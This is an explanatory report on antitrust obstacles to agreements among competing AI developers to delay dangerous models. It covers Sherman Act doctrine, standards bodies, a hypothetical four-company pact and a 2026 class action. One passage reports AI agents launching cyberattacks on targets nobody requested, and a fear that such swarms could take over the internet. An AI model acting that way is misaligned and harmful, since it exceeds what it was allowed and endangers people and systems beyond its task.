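# Government-conferred antitrust immunity for joint AI safety restraint

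## The agreement the companies want and the law that stands in its way

Government-conferred antitrust immunity for joint AI safety restraint is legal protection that would let competing AI companies agree to delay or withhold a dangerous model without violating antitrust law. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, prohibits agreements and conduct that suppress competition, and an agreement among rivals to keep products off the market is close to the center of what it forbids. Some frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, nonetheless hold that certain safety measures make sense only if all frontier developers adopt them together. An agreement to do so is a joint restraint, and immunity is the general term for the exemptions and complete defenses that would remove liability for it.

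### Why no developer wants to stop alone

Suppose one frontier developer finishes a model, finds it dangerous and withholds it. Its customers still want a better model, so they buy from the next rival to release one. If that model is as capable, it is probably about as dangerous. The careful developer has lost revenue and perhaps its place among the leading developers, and the public is still exposed to the danger a few months later.

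Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, treated this worry as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019): everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each company expects to gain by defecting. In their account, care requires testing, research into a system's effects and limits on what the company can build. This puts at risk the rewards of coming first, such as customers who find it troublesome to switch and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and researchers. A company that speeds up by spending less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut their own spending. The companies then finish in roughly the order they would have anyway, with riskier systems.

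The paper puts the choice as a two-player game. Write *a* for what a company gets when both companies are careful, *b* when it is careful and the rival is not, *c* when it is careless and the rival careful, and *d* when both are careless. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the rival's being careful. Care is the rational choice when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

In an invented example, two companies each get 3 points if both take care and 1 if both are careless. If only one takes care, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. If *p* is the probability that the other company takes care, care is worth 3*p* on average and carelessness 3*p* + 1. Carelessness is therefore better by one point however much the companies trust each other, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A contract that takes 2 points from a company that cheats a careful partner reduces the 4 to 2. Carelessness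 is then worth *p* + 1, and care is better whenever *p* is above one half. An outside inspector can help to raise *p* that high. Developers want a commitment that binds all of them because penalties and inspection change this calculation, while a public statement of good intentions mostly doesn't.

Companies in a price war face the same problem. They would all earn more if they agreed to stop, but antitrust law forbids the agreement because customers benefit from the lower prices. Askell and colleagues distinguish the two situations by who gets hurt. Lower prices help the public, whereas carelessly developed AI, like pollution, can harm people who bought nothing from the company, and the company doesn't bear their losses. Anyone who wants to justify helping companies out of a collective action problem must therefore also show that the restraint protects outsiders more than it harms customers.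 A company that simply wants less competition has a strong incentive to claim that it does.

Its authors concede that the argument has limits. They assume that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they cite research finding that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which also benefit from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have already raised the minimum level of safety. That answer supports direct regulation of AI at least as much as it supports agreements among developers.

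Anthropic's record fits the theory fairly well. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave the collective action problem as its main reason. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it adds some commitments that apply only where it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. This is good evidence of how a developer will behave, but weaker evidence that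 the race works as described. A company under commercial pressure would find the argument convenient whether or not it was true, and Anthropic itself says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen.

Appeals to conscience have not done much either. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Felstead (2026) recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking every lab to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' doubt that others would follow, though it is equally possible that some saw no need to stop. By mid-2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so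 too, and that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Proposals for a coordinated pause range from voluntary parallel action to a signed contract. Felstead notes that the features of the stronger proposals that might make a pause hold, which are commitment, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement among competitors.

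### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust statute (1890), prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" (U.S. Code, *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, 2024). Taken literally, that would outlaw an ordinary business partnership. The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, according to an overview of the statutes by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

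Section 1 also requires an agreement. A developer that decides on its own to hold back a model has not made one, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone among a few large sellers as a violation. Section 1 therefore does not prohibit a company from pausing on its own, but the companies say they cannot risk doing so.

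Once there is an agreement, its legality depends on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets, without hearing any justification. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court put agreements among competitors to limit output in the same class as price fixing, because both are so likely to harm competition. The rule spares courts from measuring harm case by case, but it also excludes good justifications. Felstead notes, however, that courts may decline to apply the rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, or in an industry where competitors must agree on some things for a product to exist at all, as sports teams must agree on the rules of the game.

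Courts judge most agreements under a more thorough test, the rule of reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025) describes it as a fact-specific inquiry into the defendant's market power and the agreement's effects on competition. The court weighs the agreement's harms against its benefits, but it counts only benefits to competition, such as a better product or a lower price. Safety is hard to count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called that defense a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not argue otherwise for their own trade. Developers who argued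 that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making a similar argument, though about larger risks that fall mostly on people outside the transaction.

A violation can also be a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company (more if the gain or the victims' loss was large enough) and up to ten years in prison for an individual. According to the FTC, prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing and bid rigging. A safety pact negotiated in the open seems more likely to lead to a civil suit than to criminal charges.

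Four kinds of plaintiff can bring one:

- The Justice Department can ask a court to stop the conduct. It alone can also bring criminal charges.
- The Federal Trade Commission does not technically enforce the Sherman Act, but it can reach the same conduct through its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition."
- State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, a power that the U.S. Code gives them expressly, and most states have antitrust statutes of their own.
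- Private plaintiffs can sue for treble damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property an antitrust violation injures recovers three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee.

Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases. If subscribers to AI services proved a loss of $100 million, the judgment would be $300 million before attorneys' fees, because antitrust damages are tripled. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported a proposed antitrust class action by paying subscribers in September 2026. Friendly officials in Washington can restrain the two federal agencies, but they cannot promise that a state attorney general or a subscriber in California won't sue.

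Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the internal market. Its examples include agreements that limit production or technical development. A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to a tenth of its worldwide annual turnover. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement whose benefits meet four conditions, which the companies must prove.

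### How much each kind of protection is worth

Lawyers and lawmakers have several kinds of protection to choose from, and a company's general counsel will care mainly about which plaintiffs each one stops, and how early in a lawsuit. From strongest to weakest:

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory exemption | Makes the defined conduct no violation at all | Conduct outside the definition, and state law unless the statute covers it |
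| Affirmative defense | Defeats liability if the defendant pleads and proves it | The cost and risk of a lawsuit |
| Reduced damages | Cuts recovery from three times the loss to the loss itself | Liability, and court orders to stop |
| Agency clearance letter | Tells the companies how an agency views their plan | Suits by states and private plaintiffs |
| Guidance | Explains how the agencies analyze a type of conduct | Suits by anyone |

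The strongest protection, an exemption from antitrust law, already exists for cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Felstead (2026) cites in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, companies that exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes do not violate the antitrust laws. The Defense Production Act instead provides an affirmative defense for companies that join a "voluntary agreement" sponsored and approved by the government. This defense can end a case completely, but only after the companies have been sued and have proved that they kept to the approved terms.

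The model for reduced damages is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits plaintiffs to their actual loss and requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. The Act as written would not help much with a pause because, as Felstead observes, it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. The clearance letter comes from the Justice Department's business review process, in which companies describe a plan and ask how the department views it under the antitrust laws.

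Agency guidance is the easiest option to get, but also the easiest to lose. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration among competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way that July.

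A "safe harbor", a term used at several of these levels, is a stated set of conditions under which nobody will challenge or punish the conduct. How much protection it gives depends on who sets the conditions, because Congress can bind every court in the country, while an agency mostly binds only itself.

### Four developers and one pact

This report compares the legal routes by applying each to the same hypothetical agreement. Four frontier developers, A, B, C and D, together hold most of the market. A and B publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and alter their models. C and D keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to their models.

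The four companies agree that an outside tester will examine every new model before release. If the tester finds that a model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, its developer will withhold it for six months or until its safeguards pass a second test, whichever comes first. That finding is the capability threshold, the result fixed in advance that triggers the restraint.

The threshold resembles one in Anthropic's policy, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This will probably require precautions against theft and restrictions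 on the model's behavior that are difficult to get around.

If the second test in the pact requires something similar, C and D can pass it by screening requests on their own servers, cutting off suspicious users and securing their weights. They might be selling again within weeks. A and B will find it much harder because they publish their weights. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, and protecting weights from theft is pointless once they are public. Unless someone finds a safeguard that downloaders can't remove, A and B will have to wait the full six months each time a model crosses the threshold, or stop publishing weights.

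Their delay benefits C and D financially. A customer with suitable hardware can run a downloaded model without paying its developer for each use, which limits what C and D can charge for a comparable service. While the newest models from A and B stay off the market, customers can download only older ones, so C and D can keep their prices up. Customers who need to run a model on their own machines, such as a hospital with confidential records, have no new models to choose from.

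All of this could be true even if the four companies sincerely fear an engineered epidemic and C and D signed without considering what A and B charge. A pact among minor companies would protect nobody, so the agreement has to include developers with a large share of the market, but a pact among companies that large can also move prices. A customer who paid C more during those six months than they would have under free competition can still plead a loss, whatever reasons the four companies gave in writing.

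## Deciding whether a joint restraint needs immunity

Companies need immunity only for conduct that antitrust law would otherwise condemn, and a lot of safety cooperation doesn't fall into that category. A lawyer advising the four developers could find out whether their pact does by taking three questions in order:

1. Have the companies agreed on something, or does each decide alone? A company that decides alone needs no protection from Section 1 of the Sherman Act.
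2. Is the agreement a bare limit on output, or part of a wider collaboration that needs it? Courts usually condemn a bare limit under the per se rule, so companies that want one should have immunity first.
3. If the court applies the rule of reason instead, will it count safety as a benefit? If it won't, the companies have to show some benefit to competition or ask Congress for an exemption.

### One pausing scheme and four degrees of risk

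The answers depend heavily on how companies design a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most developed proposal, and Felstead summarizes it in five steps. Frontier models are first tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers then learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. During the pause, the developers analyze the capability and take precautions. They resume work only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

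The pact among A, B, C and D is narrower than Alaga and Schuett's scheme because it delays only the release of the model that failed. If A's model fails, C can keep training and selling under the pact, whereas the scheme would require C to stop as well.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the voluntary version, nobody promises anything, and a developer that carries on faces only public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this version because there is no agreement. *National Society of Professional Engineers* supports his view. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that antitrust law gave nobody grounds to attack an engineer's own decision not to discuss price until he understood the job. The engineers' society broke the law because it imposed that choice on the whole market.

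At the other extreme, a statute or regulation requires developers to pause. Felstead sees no violation there either, because a company that obeys a binding law is not conspiring with its competitors.

The risky versions lie in between. In one, the developers contract with each other to hire a third party to run the tests, notify one another of failures, and pause. Felstead thinks a court could well treat this as a plain output restriction and condemn it per se. In the other, each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any company's model has failed, including its own. Felstead finds this more defensible, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. If the auditor is independent and applies objective tests with no discretion, the companies have at least a respectable argument for the rule of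 reason.

The line between deciding alone and agreeing is less clear than these versions suggest, because an agreement does not have to be a signed document. A Justice Department manual that Felstead cites describes it as an understanding or meeting of minds between competitors and treats the understanding itself as the offense, whether or not anyone acts on it. OpenAI's charter shows how a company might cross the line. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the charter says OpenAI will settle the details in case-by-case agreements. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the class action filed in September 2026, subscribers allege that four real developers have already made an unlawful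 agreement.

The four developers' pact illustrates Felstead's point that whatever makes a pause hold also helps prove the agreement. The written commitment would give a plaintiff the terms. Notices of failed tests would show that each company knew what the others were doing, and a penalty for cheating would show that they regarded the promise as binding. Such evidence is a serious problem for companies that want the effect of an agreement while denying they have one, but it matters less to companies that publish their pact and defend it, since its existence would be easy to prove anyway. For them, the case depends on which test the court applies.

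### When a court will hear a defense of an output limit

Courts have long tolerated some restraints that form part of a larger, legitimate deal, which lawyers call ancillary restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court traces the idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, a 1711 case about a man who sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise lasted for a limited time and covered only the area where the bakery had operated, and it made the business easier to sell. The federal agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, since withdrawn, used a similar test, under which a restraint had to be reasonably necessary to achieve the collaboration's benefits.

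Four developers that pool their researchers to build a better test for biological risk are really collaborating, but they could build and run the test without promising to withhold models that fail it. A court might therefore accept the joint testing and still treat the promise as a naked restraint on output.

Developers might also rely on *NCAA v. Board of Regents*. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates college sports, had limited the number of football games on television. Under its plan for 1982 to 1985, no college could appear more than six times in two years or sell its games outside the plan. When two universities sued, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the association's justifications instead of applying the per se rule, because the sport cannot exist unless the colleges agree on its rules. The Court said its choice did not rest on judges' inexperience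 with the arrangement, so the case helps developers less than they might expect if they argue only that AI is new.

The association lost anyway. The trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games in a free market, and that the limit raised the price the networks paid. The Supreme Court said that a bare restriction on output needs a competitive justification even without proof that the sellers have market power. It found such a justification for the rules that made the sport possible but not for the television limit.

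In a passage very close to the developers' argument, the Court accepted that colleges could preserve amateur football only by mutual agreement, because a college that adopted the restrictions alone might soon be unable to compete on the field. But those restrictions gave the public a kind of football that might otherwise have disappeared. The developers would have to show that their pact makes possible a kind of model that nobody could sell without it. That will be difficult, because any developer can already hire an outside tester and advertise the result.

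Courts weighing a restraint also give companies little deference for needing to cooperate. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the NCAA asked for an extremely deferential review of its limits on athletes' compensation, arguing that its members must collaborate to offer their product at all. The U.S. Supreme Court (2021) applied the ordinary rule of reason, pointing out that the NCAA had monopoly power in its market.

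### Why safety counts for so little

Developers who escape the per se rule still face *Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense. The engineers' society, which had about 69,000 members, had a code that barred them from giving prospective customers any price information that would let them compare engineers before choosing one. A member whose customer insisted on that information had to withdraw from the job.

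The trial court made no finding on whether price competition had ever led to dangerous work. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the finding was unnecessary, because under the rule of reason a court considers only an agreement's effect on competition. If judges apply this reasoning strictly to AI, even overwhelming evidence that a model helps people make biological weapons would not excuse the four developers' agreement. The developers could take that evidence to Congress, where the Court wrote that arguments about an industry being special belong and may justify an exemption.

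The developers' case is also awkward to present, because the more persuasively they describe the race that makes them need each other's promises, the more their argument resembles that of the defendants who lost.

The pact differs from the engineers' ban, which covered every project, however simple, and directly suppressed price competition. The pact covers only models that fail a particular test, and it leaves each company free to set its own prices. Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause triggered by test results more favorably, because of the scale of the harm and who would suffer it. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, likewise allows that a powerful enough threat might overcome the courts' reluctance to support bare agreements to restrain innovation. Both are guesses about how judges would react to something new, and a company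 that relied on them would be taking a considerable risk.

### Standards have a better record

Product standards carry less antitrust risk. Hovenkamp distrusts a private agreement simply to slow innovation, because competitors will choose the most profitable amount of innovation, which is almost certainly less than the public needs. He instead recommends a standard-setting organization, in which companies, sometimes together with governments, agree on technical requirements. About 600 private ones operate in the United States. In the 1960s the Supreme Court was extremely suspicious of private safety standards, but courts now judge genuine ones under the rule of reason, which requires a plaintiff to prove market power and show that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality.

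Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which a federal appeals court upheld standards for commercial refrigerators set by the National Sanitation Foundation, which had rejected the plaintiff's design. Manufacturers could consult the requirements before selling a product, and states could use them to write their own rules. The court held that a challenger must show either that the organization discriminated between the challenger and its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable." This test is much more favorable to defendants than the tests in the two Supreme Court cases about engineers and football.

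He goes further and says that members of such an organization may agree among themselves not to deploy a product that has been identified as unsafe. The four developers' pact is close to such an agreement. If he is right, companies could lawfully make the pact's main promise without immunity, provided they made it within a properly run standards body. Felstead would see the same promise as competitors agreeing to keep products off the market. Which view prevails depends on whether a judge regards a model that fails the test as an unsafe product or simply as a product. An independent tester and criteria fixed in advance would make the judge more likely to regard it as unsafe. Felstead himself raises the possibility that a shared auditor could act as a standard-setting authority, since the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees standards organizations the rule of reason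 while they develop standards.

Hovenkamp also describes how companies have abused the process. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires organized votes within the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic tubing out of its building code, regardless of its merits. Plastic tubing spread quickly after the association reversed itself under threat of an antitrust suit. In *Hydrolevel*, competitors used false statements to get a standards organization to disapprove a rival's valve. In AI, developers that keep their model weights private could write a test that developers that publish theirs cannot pass. Such a test might be justified if published models are harder to make safe, but a court would want to know who wrote it and who voted for it.

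### Former enforcers prefer guidance to an exemption

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of AI capabilities need special protection. One answer offered was that existing law can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from a bare restraint. The other was that the antitrust risk is obvious whatever the motive, so companies need an exemption or guidance. The Chamber names the panel's members, who include former heads of both federal antitrust agencies, but publishes their answers anonymously and asks readers not to attribute them to individuals.

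The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed an exemption but saw some use in guidance. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications." A second accepted that fear of liability might discourage useful conduct, but saw little reason to add special exceptions to the law when a standards organization might be enough. Another preferred direct regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they did not have the right incentives. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

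One respondent rejected the idea that existing law was enough. The respondent argued that a restraint that goes no further than safety requires still suppresses competition, so someone has to weigh that harm against a benefit unrelated to competition. The respondent doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows such weighing, or that the agencies are competent to do it, and feared that courts would soon hear the same argument for every other social goal. Even so, the respondent wanted guidance rather than a statute, because agencies can amend guidance more easily when the technology changes.

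These people have long experience of deciding which cases to bring, so their confidence is strong evidence of how the federal agencies would treat sensible safety work. It is weaker evidence of what private plaintiffs would do. None of the published answers explains how a binding promise to withhold a model would survive the engineers' case in court. The Chamber also does not report how many experts answered.

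Other lawyers make a similar case for the existing law. Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, argues in a comment published by the Mercatus Center that coordination on standards and safety testing is often good for competition, and asks the agencies for clearer guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Felstead partly agrees with them. He opposes any general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies, and he is mainly concerned about the binding pause, since he thinks most kinds of joint safety work would probably survive a challenge.

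### Does antitrust law actually stop anyone?

Companies may forgo cooperation that courts would uphold if their lawyers advise against it. The best direct evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he said that members had needed "a fairly conservative approach" even to discuss how to identify distillation by outsiders, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

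The same article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their in-house lawyers' worries as a central reason for not working together more. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, risk-averse legal teams would allow almost no significant contact between ordinary employees of rival companies. Delay is also a problem, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw wants to call a counterpart at another company that day and may give up if the call first needs a long legal review.

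Something similar happened in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two federal agencies found that some companies were reluctant to share information about threats because lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies said publicly that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what the law allowed. Its main effect was to clarify the law. Legal advice can evidently deter companies from conduct that is probably lawful.

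But many who report the fear want Congress to act on it. The article was written by people who developed their own legislative proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill introduced in July 2026. It acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without one.

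The companies have also cooperated without immunity. Felstead describes the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information and a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the forum to detect distillation, although they were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. This fits Meserole's testimony fairly well, since the companies cautiously discussed how to spot the problem but stopped before discussing what to do about it.

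In all of these projects each company stayed free to sell what it liked. Joint delay is missing, which could be because of antitrust law or because the companies didn't want to lose sales. Just Security offers only hypothetical examples of delay, such as several companies that would like to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release but fear losing ground if they do so alone. A real case in which companies had agreed in substance to a delay and their lawyers then stopped it would be much better evidence that antitrust law is the obstacle. For now there is a good case that fear of antitrust law inhibits conversation between companies, but only a weak one that it has prevented a pause.

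### The four developers' pact under the test

A, B, C and D have signed a contract, so there is an agreement. The contract does not cover prices, it applies only to models that fail an outside test, and one company's failed test never stops another from selling. The companies can therefore fairly argue that they have adopted a safety standard and that a court should apply the rule of reason.

The six-month limit weakens that argument. It caps the harm to customers, but it also lets a developer release a model after six months even if its safeguards have never passed the second test. A fixed delay looks more like a production schedule agreed among competitors than a safety standard. A plaintiff would argue that a safety standard would not let a dangerous product onto the market just because six months had passed.

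Under the rule of reason, the companies would still be at legal risk. They hold most of the market, so the plaintiff could probably show market power, and could point to the higher prices C and D can charge while new models from A and B are unavailable. The court would not weigh the lives the pact might save against this harm. The companies would need to show a benefit to competition, perhaps that customers buy more readily when they can trust the test, and explain why publishing the results wouldn't achieve the same benefit. A careful lawyer would advise them not to sign without some form of protection.

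They could improve their chances by dropping the six-month limit, requiring every failed model to pass before release and giving the tests to an independent standards body. Those changes would bring the pact closer to the refrigerator case. But A and B might then never be able to release a failed model with its weights, which would turn a delay into something like a permanent ban. If C and D had helped to write the test, a court might compare them to the steel makers in the plastic tubing case.

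Alternatively, the companies could give up the promise. Each would send its models to the tester, publish the results and decide alone what to release. This needs no immunity as long as they haven't privately agreed how to respond to a failure. It would restrain a company only if releasing a failed model hurt that company enough. In the invented two-company game above, a company scored one point more by being careless than by being careful. If public anger took two points from any company that released a failed model, being careful would score one point more, whatever the other company did. It is hard to know whether the public would react that strongly. The open letter of 2023 persuaded no lab to pause, but its signatories had no failed test to point to.

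## What happened when developers spoke publicly of slowing together in 2026

In September 2026, leading figures at four real frontier developers publicly said on the same day that AI progress should slow down. Four of their customers sued six days later. The companies had not signed a pact like the one among A, B, C and D, so the lawsuit tests how little communication between rivals is enough for a court to find an agreement.

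### From a July statement to a September lawsuit

In July 2026 senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani reported that they called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The same month Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-wide standards body. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing how to create one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

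Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

Amodei gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. If slowing down gained developers even an extra year or two, and they spent it on safety research, he thought they could greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask anyone to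 stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

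The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei conceded that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that he wanted the U.S. government to mediate talks between the companies or at least enable them, which would require a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. That waiver would not be enough for the second step, in which the companies would also agree on a speed limit.

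Amodei's rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to his own proposal for a standards body.

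On September 14 Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before beginning. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the company's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. On September 18 the four customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

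### What the subscribers must prove

The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under Section 1 of the Sherman Act for treble damages and an injunction. They do not object to any company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. To win damages, they have to prove that the companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably restrained competition, and that it cost subscribers money.

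The plaintiffs rely on public evidence to show that the companies made an agreement. They say the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei making the offer, the others accepting it, and Lehane confirming that work was under way. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in the complaint, only executives' public statements and press reports. However, the plaintiffs also allege a private side to the arrangement, a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July.

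An open invitation can lead to an unlawful agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each letter named all eight, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same request. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew this and then took part in the plan had joined a conspiracy, even if they never spoke to each other. Amodei's essay likewise reached every rival at once. But the distributors went on to change their contracts, and the developers did nothing comparable in their replies.

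The plaintiffs argue that an agreement about how fast products improve restrains trade because it is an agreement about output and quality. They do not claim the companies' fears are fake, and after the engineers' case they don't have to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI could kill everyone if private agreements among the largest companies control its safety.

These subscribers complain that they paid the same price for a product that improved more slowly than it would have under competition, whereas antitrust plaintiffs normally complain that a price went up. The reasoning, as Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, is that companies sell paid plans on the promise of their best models and a stream of improvements, so a customer who gets fewer improvements for the same fee has overpaid.

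### How a request for permission became evidence

The plaintiffs emphasize the waiver to argue that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They point out that Amodei said the companies would need one, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane then disclosed that the work had already begun. They add that nobody has issued a waiver, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency has ordered the companies to slow down. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-5.6, cites a WIRED report that OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown could break antitrust law.

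Companies can ask for an antitrust exemption without the request itself violating the law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not reach joint efforts to influence legislation, even when the aim is to hurt competitors. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), however, the Court added that a trial judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. This rule poses little risk to a company that only asks for an exemption, but if the company also meets with its rivals, a plaintiff could use the request to help explain the purpose of the meetings.

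Even so, the evidence is weaker than it looks. People who ask for permission often haven't acted yet, and company lawyers are expected to be cautious about the law. Altman's remark is also ambiguous. He said OpenAI would begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, but that work could mean letting in evaluators and publishing safety evidence, neither of which slows anything down. The plaintiffs need the phrase to mean the second step of Amodei's plan, and Altman had committed OpenAI only to the first.

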